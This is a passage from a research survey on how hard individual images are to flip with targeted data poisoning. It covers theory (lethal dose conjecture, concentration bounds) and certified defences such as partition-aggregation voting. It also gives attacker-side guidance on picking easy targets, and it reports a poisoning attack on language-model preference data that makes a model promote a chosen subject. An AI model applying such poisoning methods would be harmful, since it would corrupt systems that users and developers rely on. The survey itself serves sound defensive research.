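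Whole datasets also differ in how vulnerable they are to poisoning. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that used 3% poison to lower overall accuracy. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten 6s from 9s, by about 9 points for telling images of dogs from fish, and by over 30 points on a spam email dataset. They prove that linear models resist such attacks when the classes are far apart and tightly clustered, and the attacker can't use very extreme poisons.

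### Test images that depend on rare training images

Deep networks don't have groups marked out in advance, but Feldman and Zhang found test images that depend heavily on individual training images. They define the influence of training image i on test image j as:

> P(network classifies j correctly, if i is in the training data) − P(network classifies j correctly, if i is not)

When i and j are the same image, this quantity is the memorisation score of i. A score near 1 means networks label the image correctly only if they were trained on it. Measuring every score directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest.

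Images with low scores look typical of their class, while those with high scores include unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. *APEX* (2026) cites later work showing that networks learn unusual but valid images differently from mislabelled ones, so a high score can have two different causes.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those 888, only one training image had an influence this large. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Over 80% of the pairs had weaker influences, and most of those were similar-looking pictures from different sources.

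To check the estimates, they retrained networks without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the data. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.54 points, and those 888 images accounted for nearly all of the drop. The removed images had therefore done little except help networks classify a few test images that resembled them.

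These test images show that some correct predictions in deep networks depend on very few training examples. They don't necessarily have a data support of one, because an influence of 15 points isn't enough to flip most predictions.

### Does low support make an image easy to poison?

These experiments suggest that a target image is easier to flip if few similar training images support its true label. The lethal dose conjecture similarly relates how well an input resists poisoning to the number of examples needed to learn it.

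The group experiments, though limited to linear models, complicate this idea, since the size of a group did not predict how much poison was needed to flip it. A small group can be hard to flip if the model can't misclassify it without also misclassifying its neighbours, and a large one can be easy if it is well separated from the rest of the data. So counting similar images is probably too simple. Difficulty seems to depend on how much worse the model fits the rest of the data when it gets the target wrong, and data support measures that only indirectly.

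Removing training images also differs from clean-label poisoning in ways that could change which targets are easy to flip. A clean-label attacker normally alters only images from the poison class, so all the images that support the target remain in the data. For example, a test image of a plane might have a near-duplicate in the training set. If removing that one photograph is enough to flip the prediction, the test image has a very small data support. But a poisoning attack would leave the photograph in place, and the network would still learn that an almost identical picture is a plane, so the test image could be hard to poison.

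The success criteria differ too. Removal succeeds if the average margin turns negative, whichever wrong class scores highest. A poisoning attack has to produce one particular class, and a datamodel for the margin doesn't distinguish between wrong classes. Datamodels give large negative weights to some training images, typically pictures from other classes that resemble the target. A clean-label attacker is in effect trying to make more of these images, so the negative weights might predict attack success better than data support does.

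Florian Tramèr and colleagues used data poisoning to help an attacker extract private information about the training data. Their work doesn't show that atypical test images are easier to misclassify, but surveys sometimes treat the link between rare examples and poisoning as settled. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), for example, describes their work and states that attackers target atypical samples through data poisoning.

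No published study appears to directly compare the data support of individual images with the success rate of targeted attacks on them. Xu and colleagues measured attack success for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images but not data support, and Ilyas and colleagues measured data support without running clean-label attacks.

The comparison would take little work for anyone with the attack results, because Ilyas and colleagues have released their datamodels. They also found a simple shortcut that closely tracks the retrained estimates, which is to count how many of the largest weights must be added together to exceed the image's average margin. The most useful test would compare planes that all have a high EPA, since EPA can't explain why some of them flip nearly every time and others don't.

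Even a strong correlation would not show whether low support causes the vulnerability or merely accompanies it. An experiment could test this by taking a test image of a plane that resists gradient matching, removing some of its supporting training images but not enough to flip the prediction, and attacking again with the same number of poisons. If low support is the cause, the attack should succeed more often than it does after removing the same number of randomly chosen plane images.

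## What theory says about the resistance of a single input

Attack and removal experiments can't prove that an image is hard to flip. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming an attacker with unlimited computing power and asking how many training examples would have to change. Their results are about learners, meaning any procedure that turns a training set into a classifier. None of these results includes the pixel limit on clean-label poisons, so their attacker is stronger in that respect than the one in the experiments.

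### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that inputs that take more data to learn take less poison to flip. Let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which some learner gets the input right with a fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples:

> poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate for this input ≤ constant × N/n

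The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove examples. The attack succeeds if the learner does no better on the input than random guessing.

If the best learner needed 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to get one test image right and 5,000 to get another right, the first would tolerate ten times as much poison as the second, because 50,000/500 is 100 and 50,000/5,000 is 10. The constant that would convert these quotients into numbers of poisoned images is unknown, so only their ratio is meaningful. Intuitively, if the learner needs n examples and one in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so a sample large enough to learn from is unlikely to be clean.

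Wang and colleagues state the conjecture for each input separately because some inputs take more data to learn than others. Handwritten 1s, for example, are usually easier to learn than 6s, 8s and 9s, which look more alike. One can calculate the average dose from the individual doses, but not the reverse. Suya and colleagues, who studied attacks on overall accuracy, add that single-input doses may overstate the danger to a whole test set, since the poisons that flip one input may not affect another.

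The argument for the conjecture is about telling two distributions apart. Suppose that the training data come from a population U, in which the input's correct label is "car". In another plausible population, V, its correct label is "truck". The total variation distance δ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V give to the same event. Wang and colleagues prove two facts about it:

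- With n examples, no test can tell U from V with an advantage of more than n × δ. An advantage of τ therefore takes at least τ/δ examples.
- By changing δ × N examples on average, an attacker can turn N examples from U into a sample that has exactly the same distribution as N examples from V.

If δ is 1%, a learner needs on the order of 100 examples or more to tell which population they came from. The attacker needs to change about 500 of the 50,000 training examples. A learner that would correctly answer "truck" when trained on V will then also answer "truck" when trained on the poisoned set.

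The conjecture holds in two artificial problems. In one, the learner has perfect features that sort the inputs into k clusters, and only has to learn which label belongs to which cluster. This takes about k examples, and the attacker can prevent it by swapping the labels of two clusters, which affects about 2/k of the data. In the other, there are m unrelated inputs and the learner can only memorise them. It needs about m examples to come across the test input, and the attacker only has to relabel the copies of that input, which are about 1/m of the data. The test images that Feldman and Zhang found to depend on one rare training photograph resemble this second problem. For some of them, the lethal dose could be a single example if the attacker can remove that photograph.

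Wang and colleagues also prove a result for Gaussian classes, in which each of k classes forms a round cloud of points. They show that the best learner needs at least about k/Δ examples and that the attacker needs to change at most about Δ/k of the data. Here Δ is small when the input is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres. The two bounds are reciprocals, but the conjecture requires an upper limit on n and they prove only a lower one. When Δ is small, locating the centres precisely enough takes about k/Δ² examples, and a careful learner can then tolerate more poison than N/n.

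A simpler example has the same problem. Suppose that every training example is a copy of one ambiguous picture, which 51% of people label "cat" and 49% label "dog". Finding the more common label with 84% reliability takes about 2,500 examples, so N/n is 20 for a training set of 50,000. In that set, "cat" typically has about 1,000 more labels than "dog", so reversing the majority means relabelling about 500 examples, which is 25 times N/n. This ratio grows without limit as the labels approach an even split, so no single constant can cover every case.

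N/n therefore seems more reliable as an estimate of how many poisoned examples a good defence can withstand than as an upper limit on that number. Defences that take a vote among networks trained on separate parts of the data already withstand a number of that order when the networks learn efficiently. CIFAR-10 has little label noise, so the distinction may not matter much for most of its images.

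Researchers could test the idea by training networks on increasingly large random subsets of the training data and recording the subset size at which the networks reliably classify each test image correctly. That size would be an upper estimate of n for the image, which they could compare with the attack success rate.

### A theorem about rare failures

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, start from how often a learner gets an input wrong without any attack. Let p be the probability of a misclassification when the training set consists of m examples drawn at random. They prove that an attacker can force the error on every training set, and that the average number of examples the attacker has to replace is at most:

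> √(m × ln(1/p))

The replacements all have correct labels. The learner has to be deterministic, so that the same training set always produces the same classifier, and the attacker has to see the whole training set before changing any of it. In earlier attacks by some of the same researchers, the attacker went through the examples one at a time without seeing later ones, and could raise the error only in proportion to the share of data changed.

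The proof is short:

1. Call a training set bad if the learner misclassifies the input after training on it. A random training set is bad with probability p.
2. For any training set S, let f(S) be the smallest number of examples that the attacker must replace to make it bad. Replacing one example changes f by at most 1.
3. McDiarmid's inequality limits how often a function like this falls far below its average. If the average of f is a, then f equals zero with probability at most e^(−2a²/m).
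4. Since f equals zero exactly when the training set is bad, p ≤ e^(−2a²/m). Rearranging gives a ≤ √(m × ln(1/p)/2).

The attacker never needs a wrong label because every bad training set in step 1 is an ordinary, correctly labelled sample. The last step also gives a bound that is smaller than the published one by a factor of √2. For a training set of 50,000:

| Chance of misclassification, p | Average changes needed, at most | Share of the training set | Bound from step 4 |
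|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9725 | 37 | 0.07% | 26 |
| 0.3225 | 238 | 0.48% | 168 |
| 0.0012 | 580 | 1.2% | 410 |
| 0.000001 | 831 | 1.7% | 588 |

The bound rises very slowly as failures become rarer, because a result that almost never happens by chance may be quite close to the results that usually do. In 50,000 coin tosses, for example, the number of heads is usually within a couple of hundred of 25,000. It reaches about 25,340 only 0.12% of the time, but turning about 340 tails into heads in a typical sequence is enough to get there. The coin example also shows that the bound of 410 can't be improved much in general. For a particular image, though, the true number could be far lower, and one replacement would be enough if the prediction depended on one photograph.

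The first three values of p in the table are 1 − EPA for the three car images from Xu and colleagues. They stand in for p only by analogy, because 1 − EPA measures how often networks are wrong across random starts and epochs on one fixed training set, whereas p measures how often a finished model is wrong across different training sets. A stable image might have an EPA of 0.9988 only because a few networks got it wrong in the first epoch, in which case p could be much smaller than 0.0012.

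The theorem seems to conflict with the attack experiments. According to the table, changing 1% to 2% of the data is enough to flip even very stable inputs. But when Xu and colleagues raised the budget of gradient matching from 1% to 5% on ten high-EPA images, the success rate rose only from 64% to 72.5%.

Part of the explanation is that the theorem proves that suitable changes exist without giving a practical way to find them. The attacker in the proof picks the nearest bad training set, but searching for it among all possible sets of 50,000 images is infeasible. The theorem's attacker can also replace any training image with any other correctly labelled image, so they could swap the cars that most resemble the target for less helpful ones, whereas an attacker using gradient matching can only make faint changes to images from the poison class.

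The requirement that the learner be deterministic matters a great deal for stable images. Training a neural network is deterministic only if its random choices, including the starting weights, are fixed, and the attacker in Xu and colleagues' experiments doesn't know those weights. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their argument still works for a random learner if the bad event depends on the training data alone. One such event is "most random starts misclassify this image", but it could be far rarer than an error in a single run. For example, if every training set led to an error in 0.12% of random starts, none would lead to errors in most of them, so the event would have probability zero and the theorem would give no bound.

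The theorem also concerns causing any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a specific one. The same proof works if p is the chance of getting the poison class, which may be much lower than the chance of an error. Because the bound grows so slowly as p falls, this makes little difference unless random training sets never produce that label.

### Learning when the attacker knows the test input

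Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, study when learning is possible if the attacker knows the test input in advance. They use the standard definition of learnability, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), under which a class of classifiers is learnable if a learner given enough examples almost always gets its error rate below any chosen level. They assume that some classifier in the class gets every input right.

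In theory, a single input's resistance depends on how the number of poisons grows with the training set. If the share of poisons shrinks toward zero (100 poisons in 10,000 examples, then 1,000 in a million), every class that is learnable without an attack remains learnable with one. One proof uses a learner that trains on a small random sample the attacker can't predict. If b of the m training examples are poisons, the sample contains √(m/b) examples, and the chance that it includes any poison is at most √(b/m). With 50,000 examples and 500 poisons, the learner would train on ten images, with up to a 10% chance of including a poison. Ten images are too few to learn CIFAR-10, so this method only becomes useful with very large training sets.

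In some problems, an attacker who can poison a fixed share of the training data, however small, can flip almost any input. In Gao and colleagues' example, the inputs lie on two circles, one directly above the other, and the correct boundary is a flat plane halfway between them. To flip a point on the upper circle, the attacker relabels a short arc around it and the opposite arc on the lower circle. A tilted plane then fits the relabelled data perfectly and puts the target on the wrong side. With a budget of 1%, each arc needs to cover only 2.4 degrees of its circle.

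The points in this example are all vulnerable because there is no data between the circles to stop the plane from tilting. Judged by accuracy or distance, they would seem resistant, since a clean model with enough data would classify nearly all of them correctly and they are all equally far from the boundary. Real images may have similar gaps around them, which could be one reason some high-EPA images flip easily.

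Distance from the boundary is a much better guide if data fill the space evenly. Gao and colleagues also study inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, with a flat boundary through the centre. If an input lies at an angle θ from the boundary, any boundary that misclassifies it must be rotated by at least θ. The rotated boundary then gets θ/π of the clean data wrong. The attacker has to change at least half of those examples to make it fit as well as the correct one:

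> share of the data that the attacker must change ≥ θ/2π, minus a small sampling error

The bound is about 5% of the data for an input 18 degrees from the boundary, and about 1% for one at 3.6 degrees. Relabelling everything within twice the angle θ, which is 2θ/π of the data, is enough to flip the input, so the bound is within a factor of about four of what an attack needs. In high dimensions, however, most of the sphere lies very close to the boundary. The typical angle shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so a typical input becomes easier to flip.

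Gao and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours, logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the K training images most similar to the test image, so its resistance is easy to calculate exactly. If 150 of 200 neighbours are 7s and 40 are 1s, the 7s lead by 110, and replacing 55 of them with 1s produces a tie. With a large K, accuracy stayed at about 80% when the attacker could replace 100 training images for each test image.

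No such formula exists for the other models, so Gao and colleagues added copies of the test image with the second most likely label. Models with higher clean accuracy generally lost more accuracy under this attack. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to reduce overfitting, improved a network's clean accuracy but lowered its accuracy under attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that models which memorise their training data may be easier to poison. That fits this attack well, because a model that memorises easily will also memorise a mislabelled copy of the target. But a clean-label attacker can't add such copies, so the result doesn't show that accurate networks are more vulnerable to attacks like gradient matching.

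### The best possible error rate

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, calculated how well the best learner can do when the share of poison, η, stays fixed. The error rate it can guarantee is proportional to:

> η × d

In this formula, d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three points in every possible way but not four. With 1% poison, the error rate would be 3% for a class with d = 3 and 10% for one with d = 10, up to a constant factor.

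This is an average over test inputs, so it doesn't show which of them are vulnerable. The lower bound also applies to a distribution designed to be difficult, and real data may be easier. The formula gives no information for deep networks. A network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so with η at 1% the formula gives at least 500, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

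Hanneke and colleagues also define an exact measure of resistance for a single input, called the optimal certificate. It is the largest share of the training examples that an attacker could replace, in any way, without changing the prediction. Computing it could require checking infinitely many training sets, but unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

Poisoning does more damage if no classifier in the class is perfect even on clean data. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can then force any deterministic learner to make about twice as many errors as the best classifier in the class. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, settled the open question of whether randomness helps by proving that it does. The lowest error a randomised learner can achieve exceeds the best classifier's by on the order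 of √(d × η), ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the attacker can see the learner's random choices. For d = 1 and 1% poison, √(d × η) is 10%, compared with 1% for d × η. Noisy or ambiguous data may therefore leave many more inputs open to attack.

### Predictions that are provably correct

A prediction can be stable under poisoning and still be wrong. For example, a classifier that always answers "negative", whatever its training data, can't be poisoned, but it mislabels every positive input. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, therefore look for guarantees that a prediction is correct. Their learner gives each input a label and a robustness level, expressed as a share of the training data. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than that share and the true rule belongs to the class of classifiers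 under study.

To compute the level for a two-class problem, the learner finds, for each label, the classifier that best fits the training data among those that give the input that label. Suppose the best classifier that calls a picture a car makes no errors on 50,000 training examples, and the best one that calls it a truck makes 600. If the picture showed a truck, the true rule would disagree with at least 600 of the training labels, so the attacker must have corrupted at least 600 examples. The label "car" is therefore correct if the attacker corrupted no more than 599.

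This calculation starts from training data that the attacker may already have changed. If the 600 errors are on clean data instead, an attacker can do damage by relabelling only 300 of the examples on which the two classifiers disagree. Both classifiers then make 300 errors, and no learner can tell from the data which one is right. Balcan and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit, because their learner is confident about every input for which any learner could offer the guarantee.

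The measure is very similar to the loss difference that predicted difficulty in Rose and colleagues' experiments on groups. By both measures, an input is hard to flip if every classifier that gets it wrong fits the rest of the data badly. Balcan and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this pattern, but only for learners that can find the best classifier in their class.

If the boundary between classes is flat and inputs are spread evenly through a nine-dimensional ball, a learner can be confident about over 80% of inputs when 1% of the training data is poisoned. The guaranteed share is about 1 − π√d × 0.021, where d is the number of dimensions. It drops to 34% at 100 dimensions and reaches zero at about 230, far fewer than the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

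Deep networks are flexible enough to fit the whole training set and also give one more image almost any label. The best classifier that calls the car a truck may then make no training errors, in which case the learner has to abstain on nearly every image.

Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, deal with this by also measuring how complex, or unnatural, a classifier is. For a given number of poisons, their learner reports a label, the complexity of a classifier that gives this label, and the lowest complexity at which some classifier could give a different label. Anyone who believes the true rule is simpler than this lowest complexity can trust the prediction.

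Suppose ten positive training points lie on a line, at positions 1 to 10, and we measure a classifier's complexity by how many times it switches between positive and negative along the line. Calling everything positive takes no switches. Calling a new point at 5.5 negative takes two, because there are positive points on both sides. Calling a new point at 1.5 negative also takes two if the training data are clean. But if one example may be poisoned, a classifier can treat the point at 1 as the poison and call everything below 2 negative, which takes only one switch. The point at 1.5 is then less protected than the point at 5.5, which still takes two switches to call negative.

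A classifier's complexity can also depend on how close its boundary comes to the test input. If positive examples surround an input, a classifier that labels it negative must have a boundary between the input and those examples, and Blum and Saless count the classifier as more complex the closer that boundary is to the input. This measure combines distance from the boundary and support from similar images, the two explanations for why high-EPA images resist poisoning. Blum and Saless give efficient algorithms only for some simple settings. Using their method on CIFAR-10 would require a complexity measure that suits real images and is computable for deep networks.

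## Guarantees that hold for one image at a time

Researchers can prove how much poisoning a deep network's prediction can withstand. Guarantees for ordinary training tend to be weak, so the leading defences change how the classifier works. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) replace the single network with a vote among many, each trained on a different part of the data. For each test image, they calculate a certified radius, the number of training-set changes that are guaranteed not to alter the prediction, whatever those changes are.

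### Deep partition aggregation

The method has three steps:

1. Assign each training image to one of k parts by a fixed rule. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. Train one network on each part.
3. Show the test image to all k networks and predict the class with the most votes.

The rule assigns each image to a part using only that image, so adding or removing one image never moves another to a different part. Each such change therefore affects only one part and the network trained on it, and changes at most one vote. Levine and Feizi also sort the images within each part and fix the random seed, so that an unchanged part always produces the same network.

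If a network switches from the leading class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two votes. The radius is therefore about half the gap:

> certified radius = (votes for the predicted class − votes for the other class − t) / 2, rounded down

The guarantee is the smallest result over all the other classes. Ties go to the class with the lower number in the dataset's list, so t is 1 if the other class has the lower number and 0 if the predicted class does.

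Suppose 250 networks vote on a picture of a car. "Car" gets 130 votes, "truck" gets 60, and other classes share the remaining 60. The gap is 70, so the radius is 35. After 35 changes the vote could be tied at 95 each, but the prediction would still be "car" because cars come before trucks in CIFAR-10's list. If the picture showed a truck, with 130 votes for "truck" and 60 for "car", a tie would go to "car", so the radius would be 34. If the vote were 90 to 89, the radius would be zero, because one change could reverse the result.

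The formula also works for a single poison class. If "ship" has 20 votes, 55 or fewer changes to the training data cannot make the model classify the car as a ship.

A change here means adding or removing one image. Altering an image counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part from the original. A radius of 35 therefore covers only 17 altered images. A gradient-matching attack with 500 poisons counts as 1,000 changes. This formula never gives a radius above half the number of parts, so covering that many changes with it would take at least 2,000 parts of about 25 images each.

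Networks trained on so few images are poor classifiers. Levine and Feizi report these results for CIFAR-10:

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |

The median is over the whole test set, counting misclassified images as having no certificate. With 1,000 parts, the vote misclassifies more than half of the images, so there is no median radius.

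### How much the radius varies between images

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, repeated the experiment with 50 parts and reported the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified at several attack sizes. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives the distribution of radii:

| Certified radius | Share of test images |
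|---|---|
| Misclassified | 29.85% |
| 0 | 2.30% |
| 1–2 | 4.70% |
| 3–4 | 5.08% |
| 5–9 | 11.63% |
| 10–14 | 12.98% |
| 15–19 | 14.10% |
| 20–25 | 19.36% |

Almost a fifth of the images are within five changes of the highest possible radius, while 12% are classified correctly but have a radius below five. Luck in how the data was split can't explain this spread. If each network independently had a 56% chance of voting correctly on every image, fewer than one image in a thousand would get the 40 or more correct votes needed for a radius of 20.

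With 250 parts, the radii vary even more. About 10.5% of test images have a radius between 1 and 9, and 9.25% have a radius of 60 or more.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) reports certified shares with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points across 16 repetitions with 50 parts. This small spread suggests that mostly the same images get large radii every time, but it doesn't prove it.

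A large radius means that many small networks, trained on separate data, agree on the image's label. EPA also measures agreement between networks, but those networks all train on the same 50,000 images. A plane whose label depends on one near-duplicate in the training set could have a high EPA and a small radius, because every network used to compute EPA would train on the near-duplicate but only one of the voting networks would.

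### Getting larger radii from the same data

The basic method assumes that every poison lands where it does the most damage, in a part whose network votes for the predicted class. Finite aggregation, which Wang and colleagues introduced, makes this assumption less pessimistic by using each image to train several networks. With k = 50 and d = 32, for example, it splits the data into 1,600 small parts and trains 1,600 networks. Each small part goes to 32 networks, and each network still trains on about a fiftieth of the data.

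One poison now affects a known group of networks, and an attacker may gain nothing by flipping some of them. Suppose a small part goes to four networks, of which two vote "car", one "truck" and one "ship". An attacker who wants "truck" can narrow the gap by two votes for each "car" network flipped and by one for the "ship" network, but gains nothing from the network that already votes "truck". The total is five votes, instead of the eight that the basic method would assume. To find the radius, Wang and colleagues add up the effects of the small parts, starting with the most damaging, until the total closes the gap.

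With 50 parts and d = 32, this calculation gave 38% of test images a larger radius than the basic calculation did for the same networks, with an average increase of 1.18 among those images. With 250 parts and d = 16, half of the images had a larger radius, with an average increase of 3.21. This method requires d times as much training. Rezaei and colleagues put the training time at 47.3 GPU-hours for the second setting, compared with about three for the basic method.

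Bagging trains each network on a random sample of the data, so a training image may be in several samples or in none. There are far too many possible samples to train a network on each, so the vote shares must be estimated, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues report that bagging-type defences certified under 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisons and under 25% against 20, with an error rate of 0.1%. The basic partition method certified about 46% against 10 poisons using 50 parts, and about 34% against 20 using 250 parts, with no chance of error.

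Rezaei and colleagues add a run-off between the two leading classes, in which each network votes for whichever it scores higher. In the car example, the 60 networks that chose neither "car" nor "truck" now vote for one of them. If 40 of them score "car" higher, the result is 170 to 80 and the radius could rise from 35 to 45. The actual radius may be smaller because an attacker can also change which classes reach the run-off.

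The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method certifies as correct with k = 50:

| Method | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic partition vote | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| Finite aggregation, d = 32 | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Basic partition vote with run-off | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 52.55% | 21.97% |
| Run-off, 16 networks averaged per part | 52.71% | 27.47% |

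Rezaei and colleagues report much higher figures, 61.51% and 47.61%, for a run-off with 32 networks averaged per part. Going from 16 to 32 networks raised the results by less than one percentage point on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset, so the jump on CIFAR-10 needs confirming. Even these higher figures are for only 20 changes, or ten altered images out of 50,000.

### Better augmentation

The most effective improvement was to train the individual networks better. In their paper on the lethal dose conjecture, Wang and colleagues did this with stronger data augmentation, which shows a network randomly altered copies of its training images. The networks then reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB.

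The data could therefore be split into more parts without making the networks less accurate. If 500 networks vote in the same proportions as the 250 in the car example, the result is 260 to 120 and the radius is 70 instead of 35. Wang and colleagues found that the number of changes the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, at similar accuracy.

The conjecture predicts this if inputs that can be learned from less data tolerate proportionally more poison. A comparison between datasets is also consistent with it. Levine and Feizi's networks reached 77% accuracy on handwritten digits with just 50 training images each, and their median radius was 448 on the digits, compared with 9 on CIFAR-10.

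The support for the conjecture is limited, however. Under the radius formula, doubling the number of votes in the same proportions doubles the radius, so the experiment tested whether augmentation lets networks learn from less data, not the conjecture's harder claim that no defence could do much better. Wang and colleagues also trained the augmented networks for three to five times as many epochs, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, so augmentation may not explain all of the improvement.

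### Exact certificates

The certificates above assume that one change is enough to flip any network's vote, so they give only a lower bound on the number of changes needed, while an exact certificate gives the true number. This assumption may be realistic for a network trained on 50 images, but less so for one trained on 5,000.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate exact certificates on CIFAR-10 against attackers who can change labels but not images. They use infinitely wide networks, which are mathematically equivalent to simpler models called kernel methods. With strong enough regularisation, the score for a class is the sum of the test image's similarities to the training images with that label. This scoring works like the nearest-neighbour vote that Gao and colleagues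 analysed, except that more similar images count for more.

The attacker's best strategy is then to relabel the most influential training images first. With two classes, relabelling an image reverses its contribution, so the prediction flips once the relabelled contributions add up to more than half of the total score. Take two test images that both have a score of 10:

- The first gets contributions of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 from five training images. Relabelling the top two is enough, since 4 + 3 is more than 5, so the radius is 1.
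- The second gets 0.5 from each of 20 training images. The attacker has to relabel 11 of them, so the radius is 10.

The model is equally confident about both test images, but its prediction for the first depends on a few training images. Ilyas and colleagues found similar differences in deep networks when they removed training examples. Here the link between depending on a few training images and being vulnerable is exact, but only for label changes.

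Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combine these calculations across a partition vote by finding the smallest set of label changes that would overturn it. For one type of heavily regularised model, splitting the data more finely weakened the guarantee, lowering the median radius among correctly classified images from 219 label changes with 10 parts to 173 with 1,000. Levine and Feizi had already certified a higher median of 392 label changes with 1,000 parts and a different model. Their method learned features from all the images without using their labels and split only the labels, which kept accuracy at 89%.

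Using a single model with no partitions, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 networks certified none against more than 500. The single model also had much higher certified accuracy than a partition vote among models of the same type. Certificates that rely on splitting the data can therefore miss resistance that a model already has.

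These results are a large advance on *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), whose method was practical for only a few hundred training examples. But the CIFAR-10 model applies an infinitely wide layer to features from a network already trained without labels, which makes it very different from an ordinary network trained from scratch. The certificate is only approximate for a layer of finite width, and it gives no protection against clean-label poisons.

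*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) covers small changes to correctly labelled examples. It writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final prediction as one optimisation problem. Solving that problem completely finds the worst possible attack and proves that it is the worst. The paper does this only for small linear models, and each guarantee applies to one set of starting weights and one order of the training data. An earlier method from Sosnin and colleagues instead bounds the effect of poisoning at each training step. It works on larger networks without changing how they train, but the bounds can become too loose to guarantee anything.

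### Certified radius and actual difficulty

A certified radius from a partition vote does not determine how hard the same image is to flip in an ordinary network trained on all the data. The image could be easier or harder to flip there, because one poison can influence the whole network instead of a single vote.

Even for the voting ensemble, an attack can fail when the radius is zero. The attacker still has to find a change that flips the right network's vote, and known attacks may not find one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an existing attack on language models that poisoned 10% of the preference training data to make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time on a single model but less than 2% of the time on an ensemble of 20. The basic radius formula can guarantee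 a vote among 20 models against at most ten changes, so the ensemble almost certainly resisted far more poison than the formula could cover. An attack designed to beat the ensemble might do better.

A large radius can protect a wrong label too, which is why the certified shares above count only correct predictions.

Each radius also assumes that the attacker uses every allowed change against that one image. In the test with 50 parts, Wang and colleagues found that 2.3% of test images were correctly classified but had no guarantee against a single change. Yet they proved that no single change could lower accuracy on the whole test set by more than about 1.4 points, because different images need different poisons.

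Levine and Feizi, Wang and colleagues, and Rezaei and colleagues all judge their defences by the share of images certified, which doesn't show whether images with larger radii are also harder to flip in an ordinary network. Anyone who already has attack results for individual images could check this with little compute, since training 250 small networks takes about three GPU-hours and gives vote counts for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They could then compare the vote gap between the true class and each poison class with the success rates that Xu and colleagues measured, including among planes with nearly identical EPA.

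## What the differences mean for attackers, evaluators and defenders

A resistant image is an obstacle only to an attacker who needs that particular image misclassified. An attacker who wants one specific bag to pass as safe has to work with that bag, however hard it is to flip, while one who would settle for any misclassified plane can skip the difficult ones. With gradient matching at a 1% budget, the average success rate of 79% on planes therefore overstates the chances of an attacker who needs a resistant plane and understates those of an attacker who can choose.

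### Choosing a target

An attacker whose target image resists poisoning can add more poison, which sometimes helps, as it did for high-EPA dogs. A different wrong label can help too, if more than one would serve the attacker's purpose, and it made a large difference for ships. The attacker may also be able to use a different picture of the same thing, since only about half of Koh and Liang's photographs of one dog flipped.

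An attacker who is free to choose the test image and the poison class may not need any poison. In 1,135 of the 9,000 such combinations that Xu and colleagues tested, clean networks already predicted the poison class. Anyone with a copy of the classifier could look for such mistakes and use one.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could help attackers find easy targets. They consider the risk limited because attackers could always find easy targets by running attacks, and the measures only make the search cheaper. It becomes much cheaper. These are approximate times on one GPU for CIFAR-10, scaled up from the times they report:

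| Method | One image, all nine poison classes | All 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
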